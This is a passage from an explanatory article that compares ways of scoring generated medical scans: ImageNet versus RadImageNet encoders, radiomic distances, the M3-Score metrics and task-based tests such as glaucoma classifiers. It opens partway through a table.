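| None | 20% | 1.48 | 3.67 |
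| ADA | 24% | 1.24 | 1.89 |
| APA | 10% | 1.37 | 2.22 |
| DiffAugment | 34% | 0.78 | 4.67 |

Experts mistook DiffAugment's images for real ones most often. These images had the lowest Fréchet distance with the ImageNet encoder and the highest with the RadImageNet encoder, even though RadImageNet contains about 300,000 CT scans.

Three radiologists ranked the chest X-ray generators after seeing 35 images from each, and all seven ImageNet encoders produced the same ranking as the radiologists. The four RadImageNet encoders produced different rankings from one another, but all placed the radiologists' second choice last or tied for last.

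On the heart scans, the two groups of encoders agreed much more closely. One RadImageNet encoder ranked the four generators in the same order as every ImageNet encoder, and all the RadImageNet encoders ranked the generator without augmentation last.

The ImageNet encoders did better overall, but the human evidence is limited. Each generator's error rate is based on 50 answers about ten generated images, so the difference between 20 and 24 percent is only two answers. Woodland and colleagues also report a significant correlation of 0.475 between the SwAV distance and the experts' ratings, but its *p*-value of 0.064 is above their own threshold of 0.05.

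### Why medical training might not help

Woodland and colleagues suggest that a network trained to detect disease may focus on small regions and so be poorly suited to assessing the whole image. They add that it may not work well on kinds of scan or groups of patients that were not in its training data. RadImageNet has no X-rays, for instance, which might explain the results on chest images but not those on the liver. They did not test either explanation.

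The labels may explain this better than the images do. A network trained on RadImageNet's labels could learn features just as narrow as Inception's, and ImageNet at least covers a wide variety of shapes and textures. One way to test this is to train a network on the same medical images without their labels, as was done for the encoder described below.

The experts judged whether a scan looked real, not whether a lesion had the right edge or size. Scores from an encoder that responded to lesions could therefore differ from the experts' ratings and still be accurate about the lesions.

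On the brain scans, the RadImageNet encoders may have detected a real defect that the experts missed. For the generator trained with DiffAugment, all four RadImageNet distances were between 350 and 1,551 times the real-real baseline, compared with at most 60 times for the other three generators. The experts noticed nothing wrong and took half of the generated scans for real. But Woodland and colleagues report that training had gone wrong on this collection, and SwAV's distance for the same generator also rose sharply.

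The study is good evidence that medical training alone doesn't make an encoder better at measuring how realistic images look, but it isn't evidence that ImageNet features capture what matters clinically.

### Measurements defined in advance

Another approach avoids learned features. Radiologists and physicists have long used formulas, called radiomic features, to measure the brightness and texture of scans. One example is texture contrast, the average squared difference between the grey levels of neighbouring pixels. If half of the neighbouring pairs have equal levels and the other half differ by two, the contrast is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 4 = 2. Blurring an image lowers its texture contrast.

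Konz and colleagues introduced the Fréchet Radiomic Distance (FRD), which applies the Fréchet formula to a standard set of radiomic measurements. According to the summary in *M3-Score*, they tested it on detecting unfamiliar kinds of scan, on programs that convert one kind of scan to another, and on images generated from scratch. It did better than FID, KID and CMMD, remained stable with few images and correlated strongly with radiologists' ratings of quality. *M3-Score* objects that measurements of brightness and texture miss more complex anatomy, but does not compare its own method with FRD.

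A clinician can learn more from FRD's features than from Inception's, because each FRD feature has a definition and can be compared separately. FRD is still a single number, so a clinician can't tell from it which feature is wrong. Even comparing the features separately may not locate a fault, because low contrast across a whole brain scan could come from a blurred tumour or from healthy tissue that is too smooth.

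Staff at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) have built a toolkit that reports its results separately. The toolkit, described in *Beyond Fidelity* (Kahaki, Webber and colleagues, 2026), compares generated and real scans on features the user chooses and reports whether patient information is missing. One of its scores is the share of generated images that break at least one rule, such as a limit on cell shape.

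In a demonstration on 160 generated microscope images of tissue, 1 to 5 percent fell outside the range of the real images on individual features, most often brightness and colour. A pathologist can understand this result directly. Checking the range is a weak test, though, because a generator could give every image a plausible value and still produce those values in the wrong proportions.

The results also depend heavily on which features the user chooses. Kahaki and colleagues tested 1,000 synthetic head CT cases made from a detailed anatomical model with realistic variations in the brain's arteries. The distance between the synthetic and real scans was close to zero, but it was calculated only from average brightness, so it doesn't show whether the arteries were right. The toolkit can also measure how much blood vessels twist, which would have been more relevant. Kahaki and colleagues have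 not yet shown that any of the scores predict how useful the scans are for a medical task.

### Fidelity, memorisation and coverage

*M3-Score*, from September 2026, returns to learned features but reports three numbers instead of one. Its encoder, RadioDINO, trained on RadImageNet without using the labels. The three scores use features from different depths of the network:

- **Fidelity** is a maximum mean discrepancy with Gaussian kernels of five widths, computed on the last layer. Lower is better.
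- **Memorisation** is the share of generated images that lie unusually close to a real one. The threshold is the median distance from a real image to its nearest real neighbour.
- **Coverage** is the measure that Naeem and colleagues proposed, with *k* = 5, computed on an early layer.

The researchers compared five sets of 500 images with 500 real brain scans, each from a different patient:

| Set | Fidelity distance | Memorisation | Coverage |
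|---|---|---|---|
| Real brain scans of other patients | 0 | 0.478 | 0.970 |
| Brain scans from a diffusion model | 0.073 | 0.010 | 0.384 |
| Brain scans from a weaker diffusion model | 0.216 | 0 | 0.002 |
| Generated chest CT scans | 0.398 | 0 | 0 |
| Generated photographs of the retina | 0.459 | 0 | 0 |

The second row shows why separate scores are useful. The diffusion model's scans are hard to tell from real ones by eye, but they cover only 38 percent of the real set. New real scans have a coverage of 0.970, almost equal to the 0.969 that Naeem and colleagues' formula predicts.

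The memorisation score is harder to interpret. *M3-Score* treats lower values as better, but new real scans score 0.478, because about half of them lie closer to a reference scan than the median distance. A perfect generator would score about the same. The zeros in the table therefore show that the images are far from real scans as well as not copied from them. When the researchers replaced 30 percent of the diffusion model's scans with near-copies of real ones, the score rose to 0.308, as it should. But the effect was this clear only because the model's own scans almost never came close to real ones. With a better generator, the copies would be mixed with many legitimate near neighbours.

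The encoder separated real brain scans from the diffusion model's much better than Inception did. When one real scan was paired with one generated scan, the generated one was farther from the average real scan 82 percent of the time in the encoder's features, compared with 56 percent in Inception's and 58 percent in CLIP's. This suggests that training on medical images can produce useful features when it does not depend on labels. The result doesn't contradict Woodland and colleagues, who measured agreement with experts rather than the ability to detect a difference. *M3-Score* includes no study with radiologists.

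To test the response to tumours, the researchers added noise either to a tumour or to a healthy region of the same size and shape on the other side of the brain. They then divided the change in the score for the tumour by the change for the healthy region:

| Strength of noise (grey levels, out of 255) | Ratio with RadioDINO | Ratio with Inception |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | No change detected | 1.13 |
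| 30 | No change detected | 1.09 |
| 45 | 1.71 | 1.10 |
| 60 | 1.57 | 1.10 |
| 90 | 1.39 | 1.08 |

Strong noise in a tumour changed the RadioDINO score more than the same noise elsewhere, while the Inception score changed by almost the same amount in both cases. However, the two weakest noise levels in the table changed the Inception score but not the RadioDINO score. The ratio of 1.71 is also uncertain, with a 95 percent interval from 0.94 to 2.14.

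Another test in *M3-Score* raises a more serious doubt about its fidelity distance. Real scans with a black square, 64 pixels wide, added in the centre had a fidelity distance of 0.044, which is better than the 0.073 of the diffusion model's scans. FID ranked the two sets in the opposite order, with 212.7 for the scans with squares and 68.4 for the generated ones. *M3-Score* presents this as resistance to irrelevant artefacts, but a scan with the middle of the brain blacked out is much less useful than one with flaws that are hard to see.

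A clinician can use the three scores to tell poor image quality from missing variety, and a fourth calculation ranks individual images by their distance from the average real scan. None of the four identifies which feature is at fault. Low coverage could mean that the generator never produces small tumours, or that it produces every skull in the same shape.

The choice of reference images also matters more for medical scans than for photographs. Neighbouring slices from one patient are nearly identical, so 500 slices may come from only a few people. When the researchers simply took the first files in the collection, the score showed a difference between two sets of real scans because they came from different hospitals.

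### Testing the images on a task

If generated scans are meant for training a diagnostic program, one can test them by training the program on them and measuring how well it does on real patients. *A Pragmatic Note on Evaluating Generative Models with Fréchet Inception Distance* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared this test with FID for retinal images.

Their main task was to detect glaucoma, an eye disease, in photographs. The training set had 2,616 photographs with signs of glaucoma that needed referral and 78,537 without. The researchers added 75,921 generated images of glaucoma to make the groups equal, trained two classifiers, and tested them on real photographs. They repeated this with images from each of ten checkpoints of StyleGAN3, a successor to StyleGAN2, and seven versions of a diffusion model that used different numbers of steps.

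Over the ten StyleGAN3 checkpoints, FID fell from 176 to 17, but the classifiers tended to get worse. The rank correlation (Kendall's τ) was 0.69, on a scale the researchers set so that 1 means complete disagreement between FID and the task. This means that in about 38 of the 45 possible pairs of checkpoints, the one with the better FID produced the worse classifiers. Distances based on CLIP and KID gave the same correlation. RETFound, an encoder trained on retinal images, did only slightly better at 0.64.

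Wu and colleagues suggest that images from later checkpoints may have less variety, too few difficult cases or some wrong labels, but they don't claim to know the cause. The classifiers may also have learned to recognise crude fakes as a separate group, so that the fakes had little effect on how well they classified real photographs. As in Nierula and colleagues' test with faces, the checkpoints come from a single training run, so the correlation may have little to do with FID in particular.

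For the diffusion model, FID was not significantly related to the task. The same was true of seven versions of another diffusion model, which made cross-sectional images of the retina for training segmentation programs. With only seven versions, a correlation has to reach about 0.7 to be significant, so these two tests could easily have missed a moderate one. In the second test, FID was also computed against just 50 real images, far too few to estimate the covariance reliably.

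Deo and colleagues ran an existing segmentation program on generated scans and estimated its accuracy, instead of training a program on the scans. On scans of blood vessels in the brain, a GAN scored 0.67 and a variational autoencoder, an older kind of generator that often makes smooth images, scored 0.86, although several distances had ranked the GAN higher. But this test measures how easily a program can outline the vessels, not whether they are anatomically correct.

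Evaluating on a task can also miss serious faults. When Deo and colleagues removed the rarest arrangement of the artery, the estimated accuracy fell only from 0.907 to 0.904. Duplicating up to 45 percent of the scans made no difference either. The program outlined each remaining scan as well as before, so its accuracy could not reflect what was missing from the set.

Training and testing a diagnostic program is the most direct way to find out whether generated scans help with a particular diagnosis. This takes much more computing than FID, and the result applies only to that diagnosis. A clinician also can't tell from a lower accuracy which feature of the scans is wrong.

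### Comparable scores or meaningful ones

FID's main practical advantage is that everyone can use the same network. If a hospital trains its own encoder, other groups can't compare their results with the hospital's. Woodland and colleagues also warn that developers who train their own encoders are in effect designing the test for their own generators. Protein FID uses a specialised encoder and has a similar limit, because its scores mean nothing outside protein design.

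Dividing by a baseline, the distance between two sets of real images, doesn't make scores from different encoders comparable. For the chest X-ray generator trained without augmentation, Woodland and colleagues found a distance of 12.5 times the baseline with Inception-v3 and 701 times with a related network, although both encoders had trained on ImageNet. Even FID scores are less comparable in medicine than they seem, because the image collections are often small. In *M3-Score*, the same diffusion model had an average FID of 169.5 with 25 images and 67.3 with 500.

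The fat-to-gland ratio, at the other extreme, is useless for scoring images of retinas or brains, but a breast radiologist can see at once what it means if a generator produces too few dense breasts. Kahaki and colleagues doubt that a universal pass mark would be appropriate even within medicine, because what a score means depends on the type of scan, the features and the intended use.

Researchers in a field could make some of their results comparable again by agreeing on a short list of measurements, a set of reference patients and a sample size before anyone scores a generator. They could then compare results within breast imaging, for example, though not between breast imaging and ImageNet. Comparisons within breast imaging are more useful to a hospital deciding whether to train a cancer detector on generated mammograms.
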